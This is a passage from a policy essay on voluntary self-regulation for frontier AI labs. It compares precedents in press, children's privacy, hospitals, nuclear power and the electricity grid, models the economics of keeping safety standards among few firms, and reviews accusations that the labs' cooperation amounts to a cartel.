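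The chemical evidence is stronger than the AI evidence, but it is narrower than you might expect from the number of papers. All the studies of Responsible Care concern one programme in one country, and several share authors or data. They also report averages across thousands of plants, many owned by companies little known to the public. There are only about a dozen frontier labs, and journalists follow each one closely, so a lab may find it harder to hide behind its industry's reputation than a small chemical company did. On the other hand, a lab has rivals close behind it and much more money at stake.

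State laws on incident reporting may soon provide better data, because they apply to large developers whether or not they have signed a voluntary code. If the states publish enough detail, researchers could compare signatories with other labs, as King and Lenox did with chemical companies. But there are so few labs that researchers may never be able to separate the effect of a code from the effects of other differences between the companies.

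## What official backing achieved for self-regulation in other sectors

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, received official praise but no legal standing. Governments have given other industry bodies much more, from a formal seal of approval to the power to fine their members. Five cases from Britain and the United States each relied mainly on a different measure. Most of the industry ignored the scheme with the weakest backing, and no company can leave the one with the strongest.

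### Recognition: the British press

In July 2011 the British public learned that a private investigator working for the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had intercepted the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. The government asked a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to hold an inquiry into the press. He recommended that newspapers regulate themselves through a body independent of both publishers and politicians. If ministers had approved such a body themselves, they would have seemed to control the newspapers that report on them, so a 2013 royal charter provided for a separate Press Recognition Panel. Any press regulator can ask the panel to assess it against 29 criteria, including independence, funding and low-cost arbitration for people with legal claims, according to the panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025).

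A recognised regulator can investigate its members and fine them up to £1 million. But recognition alone gave publishers little reason to join one, because strict regulation is burdensome and few readers ask who regulates their newspaper. Parliament therefore added a financial incentive through rules on legal costs in cases such as libel, in section 40 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*.

Suppose each side in a libel case spends £400,000 and the newspaper wins. Normally the claimant has to repay most of the newspaper's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that could have joined a recognised regulator but hadn't would usually have had to pay both sides' costs, £800,000 in all, even though it won. A member newspaper would usually not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost. A court could have departed from either rule if arbitration couldn't have settled the dispute or if fairness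 required it. *Media Bill* (2024), a briefing from the News Media Association, the publishers' trade association, called the rule "an unprecedented barrier to justice".

The rule could not apply until the panel had recognised a regulator. It recognised Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers, on 25 October 2016. A week later the government opened a consultation on whether to bring the rule into force, and national newspapers printed coupons that readers could send in to support its repeal. In 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would not use the rule, citing "seismic changes" in the media since the inquiry, as the Law Gazette reported. Parliament repealed it through the *Media Act 2024*, as it rushed to finish business before a general election.

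The large national newspapers never joined a recognised regulator. Many of them, including The Times and the Daily Mail, belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a body the industry set up in 2014, while The Guardian and the Financial Times have their own arrangements, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government backs down over punitive costs for unregulated newspapers*. IPSO has said it does not intend to seek recognition. The scheme has failed by the panel's own measure of success. The panel said in its first annual report that success would mean having "all or most publishers" as members of a recognised regulator, according to Inforrm's *Press Recognition Panel Report* (2016).

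A weaker incentive did take effect in November 2015, when publishers outside a recognised regulator began to face a greater risk of exemplary damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. These provisions came into force automatically a year after the panel's creation, according to 5RB's *Crime and Courts Act* (2015), a note from a media barristers' chambers. The big publishers stayed out anyway, probably because such awards are rare.

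It is less clear how much the public lost. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (May 2026) reported that IPSO had rejected or assessed 6,284 complaints in 2025 and upheld 53, or about 0.8%. IPSO replied that the total includes repeated complaints about the same article and complaints about publications it doesn't regulate. According to Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, IPSO's committee ruled on 115 complaints that year and upheld 46% of them. Ofcom, the official broadcasting regulator, upheld 0.03% of complaints over eight months of 2025, so low rates aren't unique to private regulators.

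In nearly twelve years, IPSO had never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for serious or widespread failings. IPSO says it persuades publishers to fix problems before a fine becomes necessary. The panel has an interest in showing that IPSO is weak. Nobody appears to have tested whether Impress's members report more accurately or intrude less than IPSO's.

The press case is good evidence that recognition without much benefit attracts few large companies. It doesn't show whether the costs rule would have worked, since no court ever applied it. Ponsford, an editor at Press Gazette, wrote in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40* that the rule would have forced IPSO to accept the charter. Ministers could have used a strong incentive but gave it up under pressure from an industry that could campaign against them on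 its front pages. The Press Recognition Panel is now looking for a replacement. In October 2026, in *PRP launches Call for Information*, it asked what might encourage wider participation and what should qualify a publisher for the greater prominence that the government may give to trustworthy news.

### A safe harbour: children's privacy online

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) usually requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC enforces the law, but Congress let private programmes help enforce it. If the FTC approves a programme's guidelines, a company that follows them counts as complying with the FTC's COPPA rule.

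This protection can save companies substantial sums. In 2016 New York's attorney general found that four companies had allowed illegal trackers on their children's websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid $835,000 between them. The fourth, Hasbro, belonged to an approved safe harbour programme and paid nothing, although it agreed to change its practices.

A programme reviews its members' websites, tells them what to change, and can expel those that refuse. Members pay for the service and can choose among several programmes, much as bond issuers choose among rating agencies. The public therefore depends on the FTC to notice when a programme stops doing its job.

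TRUSTe ran one of the approved programmes and also sold general privacy seals. It told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed check. It also had to give the FTC more information about its children's programme every year and keep records on it for ten years.

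The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process again. Inside Privacy noted that the order did not mention any consequences for the companies TRUSTe had certified. A parent who relied on a seal in 2010 could not have known whether anyone had checked the website that year.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that about 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal had bad safety ratings, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for harmful downloads, spam and similar dangers. This looks like adverse selection, as in Responsible Care. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a rival with stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average, so the problem was lax entry rules more than private certification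 itself.

Edelman measured general safety, and the missed checks concerned TRUSTe's seals as a whole, so both are indirect evidence about children's privacy. Irwin Reyes and colleagues studied children's privacy directly in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018). They ran 5,855 free Android apps aimed at children and recorded what data each app sent and to whom. More than half appeared to violate COPPA, often because the developer had included another company's advertising or tracking software. Apps from developers in safe harbour programmes did little better than the rest.

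The FTC has since supervised the programmes more closely. From 2013 it required them to review every member at least once a year and report the overall results. In 2021 it removed a programme from its approved list for the first time, two decades after approving the first one. In 2025 it required programmes to publish the names of the services they certify. These reforms are sensible, but companies had legal protection for more than ten years before the government required regular evidence that the programmes justified it. A safe harbour for frontier developers could easily repeat this mistake, because legal protection starts immediately but building the capacity to check the verifiers takes years.

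### Deemed status: American hospitals

Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965. Associations of doctors and hospitals already ran a private inspection body, now called the Joint Commission, and Congress let its approval count as meeting most of the government's conditions for paying a hospital. By 2003 more than 80% of hospitals relied on that approval, according to *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

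The Joint Commission writes its own standards, inspects hospitals and can refuse to accredit them. Hospitals can ask for a state government inspection instead of seeking accreditation. They pay the Joint Commission for its inspections, and its non-profit affiliate sells them advice. The GAO's *Medicare* (2004) explained that the agency that runs Medicare could not put the Joint Commission's hospital programme on probation or withdraw its authority, as it could with other accreditors, because the Commission's status came directly from the law.

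The agency could at least check the results. It paid state inspectors to visit a sample of hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. Officials then compared the two sets of findings and considered whether each problem had probably existed when the Joint Commission visited. The GAO analysed 500 of these comparisons from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies, such as poor infection control or inadequate nursing, at 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had failed to report comparable problems at 123 of them, or about a quarter of the 500 hospitals.

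The Joint Commission answered that the same hospitals complied with 98% of Medicare's requirements, according to American Medical News (2004). Both figures are correct. State inspectors checked about 22 broad requirements at each hospital, or 11,000 across the sample, and found serious deficiencies in 2% of them. Those deficiencies were spread over many hospitals, so nearly a third of hospitals had at least one. A high average can therefore hide a serious problem at an individual hospital, such as poor infection control.

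A better objection to the GAO's comparison is that it did not count problems that the Joint Commission found and the state inspectors didn't, some of which hospitals may have fixed between the two visits. The sample also couldn't represent all accredited hospitals. The Joint Commission pointed out it had introduced a new inspection process in January 2004, though the GAO saw no basis yet for judging whether the new process was better.

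The Medicare agency had been using a poor measure of the Joint Commission's work. It divided the number of hospitals with a missed deficiency by all hospitals in the sample. If state inspectors visited 200 hospitals and found serious problems at 60, and the Commission had missed 45 of those, the agency would report a rate of 22.5%. If only 20 hospitals had problems the next year and the Commission missed 15, the rate would fall to 7.5%, although the Commission still missed three-quarters of them. The agency had also cut its state inspections from 5% of accredited hospitals to about 1%, which made it even harder to notice a decline in the Commission's work.

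Missed deficiencies matter mainly if they harm patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared 4.2 million older patients at 4,400 hospitals, some accredited and some inspected by states. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. After common operations, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Fewer medical patients were readmitted within 30 days at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), but readmission rates for surgical patients did not differ significantly.

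The researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals, but accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, so some of their small advantage may not come from accreditation. The study suggests that private inspection was about as good for patients as state inspection. Since every hospital had one or the other, the study can't show how much either achieved compared with no inspection.

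The Joint Commission stopped announcing most of its visits in advance in 2006. A second study, *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017), examined 1,984 of these surprise visits. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was about one death for every 800 patients. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were in the building, and the improvement didn't last. For an AI lab, this would be an argument for examiners who stay on site or return without warning.

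Congress ended the Joint Commission's special status in a 2008 law, and since 2010 the commission has had to apply for approval like other accreditors. It had not objected when the GAO suggested the change. The GAO's *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (2011) still found federal oversight of those hospitals "limited". Deemed status covered most of the country without thousands of extra government inspectors, and patients did no worse than under state inspection. But Congress took more than forty years to give the government ordinary control over the body it relied on.

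### A regulator and insurers in the background: nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the Three Mile Island operators had not learned of it. By December the power companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from such incidents. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

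The government helped INPO mostly by making poor safety expensive for nuclear companies. It did not supervise INPO or give it any power to punish, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. After Three Mile Island, everybody in the industry knew that an accident at one plant could bring new rules or shutdowns for all of them. In 1985 the NRC also held off on writing detailed training rules while INPO accredited the companies' training programmes. A federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993 but kept relying on INPO's accreditation.

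Insurance tied the companies together more directly. Thomas points out that private insurers provide policies of only $500 million, far less than a serious accident could cost. Above that amount, federal law makes every operator contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, no matter whose reactor had the accident. A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for another company's mistake. The operators also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums, so a company that left INPO would lose cover it would struggle to replace.

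INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including engineers and operators from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching people work and reading records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the companies at a yearly meeting. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the embarrassment of peers seeing a bad rating was among INPO's main sources of influence.

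Embarrassment was not enough to fix the management problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management in private during the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO reviewed the company's recovery plan and judged it inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter about the company's leadership, which reached the company's directors and later the press. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the plant reopened in 1989 under new managers.

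INPO had identified the problem years before the NRC acted, which supports the claim that people in the industry know where to look for problems. But the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. The company might have ignored INPO's letter too if its reactors had still been earning money. The NRC also needed INPO, because an order to shut a plant doesn't specify which executives to replace.

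The American nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they broke down less often.

INPO wasn't the only cause of the improvements, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, stationed more inspectors at plants and required changes to control rooms. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals. The evidence is therefore a long trend and detailed case histories. I think INPO probably contributed a good deal, because the improvements appeared in the daily running of plants, which it inspected closely, but nobody has measured its share.

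INPO's secrecy also has drawbacks. INPO argues that operators speak more freely when their mistakes stay private, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from the public. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented years of neglect there. People living nearby had no access to INPO's assessments, so they could not have used them to ask questions earlier.

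Power companies in the 1980s also had an advantage that AI labs lack. Most sold electricity in their own territories and could pass many safety costs on to customers. They lost no business by helping another company run its reactor safely.

### Delegated binding power: the electricity grid

Electricity grids connect many companies, so one company's mistake can cut off another's customers. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, the industry formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For almost forty years its standards were voluntary, so it could ask companies to trim the trees under their power lines but couldn't fine those that didn't. By the late 1990s NERC itself wanted Congress to make the standards binding, but bills to do so had stalled.

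On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees in less than forty minutes. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, which ran the lines, had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the situation was. The outages spread across eight states and part of Canada, leaving about 50 million people without power. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties.

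Congress provided for binding grid reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the national reliability organisation in 2006, and the first 83 binding standards took effect in June 2007. They apply to every company that owns or operates a significant part of the grid, whether or not it wants to belong to NERC.

Industry specialists draft a standard, which must then win two-thirds of a vote divided among utilities, customers and other groups. NERC's independent trustees then adopt it and send it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can't rewrite a standard, but it can order NERC to produce one. After gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

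NERC and its regional bodies inspect companies and propose fines, which FERC can review. The 2005 Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million in 2009 after a 2008 blackout, though part of that went to grid improvements. Unlike INPO, NERC can therefore punish a company without waiting for a regulator to shut down a facility.

The clearest sign of an effect is in outages caused by trees. Companies must now keep branches a minimum distance from major power lines, and in most years NERC has recorded only a handful of outages from trees growing into those lines. These outages are closely tied to what the rule controls, so other causes are less likely to explain the low number than they would be to explain a change in overall reliability.

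The absence of another blackout like the one in 2003 is weaker evidence that the new standards worked. The gap between the 1965 and 2003 blackouts suggests that blackouts on that scale happen about once every 38 years. If they occur at random at that rate, there would be roughly a 60% chance of going 19 years without one even if the standards had no effect.

NERC's record on cold weather is a useful comparison within the same industry. In February 2011 power plants in Texas froze and millions of people lost electricity. After FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, NERC published a voluntary guideline instead of a binding standard. When Texas plants froze again in February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths linked to the storm. Investigators found that many plants had failed at temperatures they should have been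 able to withstand.

FERC approved binding cold-weather requirements later in 2021, and they took effect in 2023. When severe cold returned in January 2024, power plants performed noticeably better. The federal standard doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Texas had also passed its own law on winter preparation and the two storms were not equally bad. Still, the companies had known about the danger for ten years, and too few of them had spent the money when they were only advised to.

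The delay also shows a weakness in the model. NERC had binding power throughout those ten years, but its members help decide which subjects get a standard. FERC could have ordered a standard after 2011, as it did for physical security, but it didn't do so before the second disaster, so its power to demand one was of little use.

### What separated success from failure

The table compares the five cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

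| | What government gave | Cost of staying outside | Who checked the body | Result | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British press | Recognition | Very small, because ministers never used the costs rule | The recognition panel, if a regulator applied | Large publishers stayed out | Strong on membership; almost none on conduct |
| Children's privacy | Safe harbour | No protection from penalties | The FTC, loosely until 2013 | Certified sites and apps were no better, or worse | Moderate, and partly indirect |
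| Hospitals | Deemed status | A state inspection | State inspectors, on a small sample | Most hospitals joined; inspectors missed serious problems | Good comparison with state inspection |
| Nuclear power | A regulator able to close plants, and shared liability | Loss of insurance | Nobody formally, though the NRC inspected the same plants | All operators joined; safety improved | Long trend, no comparison group |
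| Electricity | Binding power | Not possible | FERC | Fewer outages from trees; slow response to cold | Good for particular rules, weak overall |

Five hand-picked cases cannot prove a general rule. They illustrate different measures, and they also differ in technology, politics and the kind of harm involved. For example, INPO may have done better than TRUSTe because of its insurers, or because a broken reactor costs its owner a lot of money while a tracker on a children's website earns its owner money. A different five might also have made recognition look better or binding power look worse. FINRA has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, and its predecessor still missed the dealers' pricing on Nasdaq.

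With that caution, the most consistent difference is whether somebody outside the self-regulatory body could see failures and act on them. The NRC had its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so INPO's members could not rely on a friendly report to keep a dangerous plant open. State inspectors exposed the Joint Commission's omissions, but the Medicare agency had too little authority to make it improve. The FTC had authority over TRUSTe but took years to act. Buyers of credit ratings did not learn how poor some ratings were until the bonds failed. An official benefit can therefore do harm if nobody checks the body, because it gives people a reason to trust the body's certificates.

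Companies also need a strong reason to belong to a self-regulatory body. Insurance gave nuclear operators a reason, and the law gave electricity companies one. Hospitals had a reason because Medicare pays for so much of their work, even though they could choose a state inspection instead. Large newspapers had almost no reason to belong. A strong reason to belong gets companies to join but doesn't make the body strict, as the missed hospital deficiencies show.

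The measures worked best where the body could define safety by things inspectors could observe, such as the distance between a branch and a power line or an operator asleep in a control room. Gavoor emphasises transparent procedures, due process and careful limits on information sharing as ways to make self-regulation credible. INPO fits this account poorly because it publishes very little and may be the most effective of the five. It could keep more secret than most bodies because a public regulator was monitoring the same plants.

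The Accord has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurers or of FERC. A lab can decline to sign it without losing customers, insurance or legal protection, just as large newspapers could decline to join Impress. The government could change that through procurement or law, but the timing may be difficult. NERC asked for binding standards for years and got them only after 50 million people had lost power. The British government had the support of an angry public in 2013, but when a regulator was recognised three years later, ministers were already looking for a way to drop the costs rule.

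## Does a market of few companies help or harm self-regulation?

A self-regulatory body for frontier AI might have only a dozen members, and customers all over the world would notice if it expelled one of the largest. A small membership could make each company more careful, because each has a great deal to lose if the industry gets into trouble. A small membership could also help a few rich companies write rules that suit themselves.

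### How concentrated the market is

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. Five of the Accord's six signatories train frontier models (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), while the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs also suggests a small number, since Thomas counted only a handful of models above it in July 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, and several Chinese developers are close behind the American ones.

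Some of these companies own parts of others. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings in 2025. Later investments and Anthropic's share sale will have changed these figures. Google and Amazon also rent computing power to Anthropic, so Google is Anthropic's competitor, supplier and shareholder. Thomas worries that companies with these ties could vote as a bloc on an industry body's board, which is one reason he wants independent governors to hold the majority.

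Open-weight models limit the leading companies' power. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn said had almost matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many people had expected. It still trailed them at hacking. Many observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it partly on the American models' answers. If so, followers may find it easier to stay close to the leaders than to overtake them.

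Some customers already switch away from American models when safeguards get in their way. Hugging Face says it used a Chinese model to fight an AI-driven attack because the guardrails on American models had hampered its defence. If every American lab adopted the same strict rule, more customers might switch, and the rule would then protect fewer people.

### Why a small group might keep its promises

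Most people can't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant damages the reputation of the whole industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that accidents at one chemical company also hurt investors in others, and that this spillover shrank after the industry launched Responsible Care, its self-regulation program. A shared reputation therefore gives companies a reason to care how their competitors behave.

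The leading AI labs seem to share a reputation too. The Accord's promise to stop models from hacking other systems followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but xAI and Nvidia also had to sign it. But an industry body can weaken this shared interest. Investors who trusted Responsible Care may have been partly right, because the programme seems to have reduced accidents, though members' pollution did not improve. If SAFA reassured customers in the same way, each lab would suffer less from its rivals' mistakes and have less reason to press them to improve.

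Large companies also lose more business when the public stops trusting their industry. Suppose an AI company, Marlow, can save $50 million by skipping its tests, but this raises the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points. The disaster would cost the industry $8 billion in lost business. If four equal companies share the market, Marlow's share of the loss is $2 billion, so the extra risk costs it $60 million on average and it runs the tests. With 20 equal companies, its share is $400 million, so the extra risk costs it only $12 million and it skips them. Neither calculation includes the harm to people outside the industry.

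Companies in a small group can also watch each other more easily. Each of four labs has only three rivals to follow, and engineers often move between them. For example, Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, had previously worked at OpenAI. But rivals can't easily see how a lab trains or tests a model before release, so they may take months to notice a broken promise.

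### When a standard can enforce itself

Economists study promises like these as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose four labs agree to test every model for six weeks, and each earns $100 million in profit a quarter. A lab that secretly skips the tests releases its models first and takes all four labs' profit, $400 million a quarter, until the others catch it. Then the agreement collapses and all four earn nothing.

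The lab's choice depends on how much it values future profits. Its discount factor, *d*, is the value today of a dollar received next quarter. If *d* is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar due in two quarters is worth 81 cents. Keeping the standard forever is then worth $100 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or $1 billion.

If the others catch a breach after one quarter, breaking the standard brings in only $400 million, so the lab complies. If they take three quarters, breaking it brings in $400 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or $1.084 billion, so the lab breaks the standard.

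The same reasoning works for any number of companies, *n*, and any number of periods before detection, *T*. If the total profit per period is 1, keeping the standard is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 1 + *d* + … + *d*ᵀ⁻¹, which equals (1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when

*d*ᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the standard holds.

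| Number of companies | Caught after 1 period | Caught after 3 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Self-regulation can therefore work with less patient companies when the group is small, but slow detection of breaches can cancel this advantage. Four companies that take three periods to detect a breach must be almost as patient as 12 that take one.

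Ordinary interest rates wouldn't cause much trouble. At 10% a year, four companies could take about three years to catch a breach and still keep their standard, while 20 would have to catch it in about six months. But a lab also discounts future profits for the chance that they will disappear. If Marlow sees a 40% chance each year that a new technology will wipe out today's profits, its annual discount factor falls to about 0.55, and four companies like it would have to catch a breach within six months.

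Companies rarely earn equal shares of the profit, and the smallest ones have the strongest reason to cheat. A company that earns 5% of the profit needs the same discount factor to keep to the agreement as one of 20 equal companies, even if it has only three rivals. Owning part of a rival slightly weakens the reason to cheat. If a lab owns 14% of one of its three equal rivals, it also loses $14 million a quarter from that stake when the agreement collapses, so the discount factor it needs with one-quarter detection falls from 0.75 to about 0.72.

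The example also assumes that a lab loses everything once the others catch it. In AI, a lab might use an untested model to start building the next one sooner and stay ahead long afterwards. If it keeps a fraction *k* of the industry's original profit after the agreement collapses, the condition becomes

*d*ᵀ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *k*).

With four companies and *k* at 10%, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the standard rises from 0.75 to 0.83. At 25% it reaches 1, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. The lab then earns as much after the collapse as it did before, and loses nothing by getting caught. A lasting lead can therefore undo a standard that would survive a temporary lead. To prevent this, somebody outside the group would have to remove the advantage, for example by suspending the model or imposing a fine as large as the gain.

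### The same conditions help price-fixing

Now suppose the four labs secretly agree to charge $200 a month for a subscription, rather than agreeing to test for six weeks. A lab that undercuts the price takes all the customers until the others notice, and the price war that follows eliminates everyone's profit. The condition for sustaining this agreement is the same as for the testing agreement. Companies that can keep a voluntary safety standard without outside help can therefore probably also keep prices high, although competition law treats the two kinds of agreement differently.

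If an industry body tells every member about the others' sales and planned release dates, members can quickly detect a skipped test, but they can also detect a secret price cut. The body could reduce the risk of price collusion by letting its own examiners see the details and telling members only whether a rival passed its tests.

Customers benefit from lower prices when a price-fixing agreement collapses, but the collapse of a safety agreement could make the public less safe, because the labs may all stop testing.

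*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that the labs are unlikely to form a cartel, mainly because Zuckerberg wants no part of one and tech executives are used to cutthroat competition. Hoffman may be right, but companies too competitive to fix prices will also struggle to keep a costly safety promise. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the danger of a cartel on these grounds and still rely on a voluntary code.

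### How a few large members can distort the rules

Established companies can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals a larger share of revenue. Suppose a new standard requires a safety team and tests costing $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a lab earning $10 billion, but 25% for one earning $200 million. Suppose also that the small lab would have taken $300 million of profit from the large one, but gives up because of the standard. The large lab then gains $250 million after paying its own $50 million. It would have this reason to support the standard even if the tests did nothing for safety.

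The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The comparison is useful, but generic drugs need some safety checks too, so a rule that is expensive for newcomers may still be necessary.

Rules can also favour one way of doing business. For example, if developers had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply fairly easily, but one that publishes its weights couldn't. The rule would give closed labs a commercial advantage while also serving an obvious safety purpose. The largest labs don't all have the same interest here. Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open-source AI, while Anthropic did not, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights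 in call for open-source AI*.

Thomas replies that taking part would cost little compared with frontier computing. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Tests costing $10 million would add 7%. Start-ups whose models fall below a computing threshold wouldn't have to join. This is a good answer for the largest models, but the threshold may not protect smaller companies for long. Banks and hospitals might ask every supplier for the body's certificate, and as computing becomes cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold.

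An industry body would also find it hard to punish its largest members. If five labs funded it equally and it expelled one, it would lose a fifth of its budget and could no longer inspect that lab's models. In a voluntary scheme, the expelled lab could carry on selling. If the law barred it from selling, thousands of businesses might lose a service they depended on, as Anthropic's customers did when the government's order forced it to switch off Fable 5. The body would probably avoid expulsion in either case. It could more credibly threaten to delay a model or order extra tests, because neither penalty would end the lab's membership.

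Money from a few companies can also affect outside evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which attacks Anthropic's proposals, says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If that figure is right, the contract is worth $200 million a year, which would be enough to make a small testing company completely dependent on Anthropic but is only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the managers responsible for it might still be reluctant to upset Anthropic.

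### Aidan Gomez's "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has become the best-known critic of the leading labs' plans to cooperate. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published on 13 September 2026, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them. He calls the arrangement "a wolf in sheep’s clothing, a cartel by any other name", and argues that these companies are using fear to gain control over the world's safety standards and the speed of progress while asking for competition rules to be relaxed.

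His first precedent is the credit rating agencies that the SEC recognised in 1975 without published criteria. He points out that there were three then and only three 25 years later. The SEC had recognised a few more in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. The case supports his demand for fair entry, since a new agency couldn't know what it had to do to compete.

Gomez's second precedent is the exemption from competition law that European car manufacturers won in 1985. They argued that modern cars were complicated and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them. AI labs could similarly argue that they should decide who is qualified to test or adapt their models. The European Commission narrowed the car exemption in 2002.

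Several start-up leaders share his concern. *'AI 안전기준' 공조에…스타트업들 "경쟁 막는 규제 장벽"*, the South Korean broadcaster SBS's account of a Bloomberg report, quotes the head of the chip-design company Cognichip, who says the leading AI companies are building a wall they have already got past. Naveen Rao of Unconventional AI worries more that common rules would reduce the variety of approaches companies try.

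Government officials have also made the accusation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging". David Sacks said the cooperation looked like a cartel and that labs could slow down without the government's permission. Two months earlier he had seen merit in Hassabis's standards body, so he evidently doesn't object to every joint standard.

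Amodei answers that he asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also wants regulation to cover all American frontier companies, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Under such a law, Anthropic would have to follow the same rules as its rivals, and government would have the final say. But the same rules can still cost some companies more than others, so this doesn't fully answer Gomez. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, went further and said the three companies needed no waiver to discuss safety.

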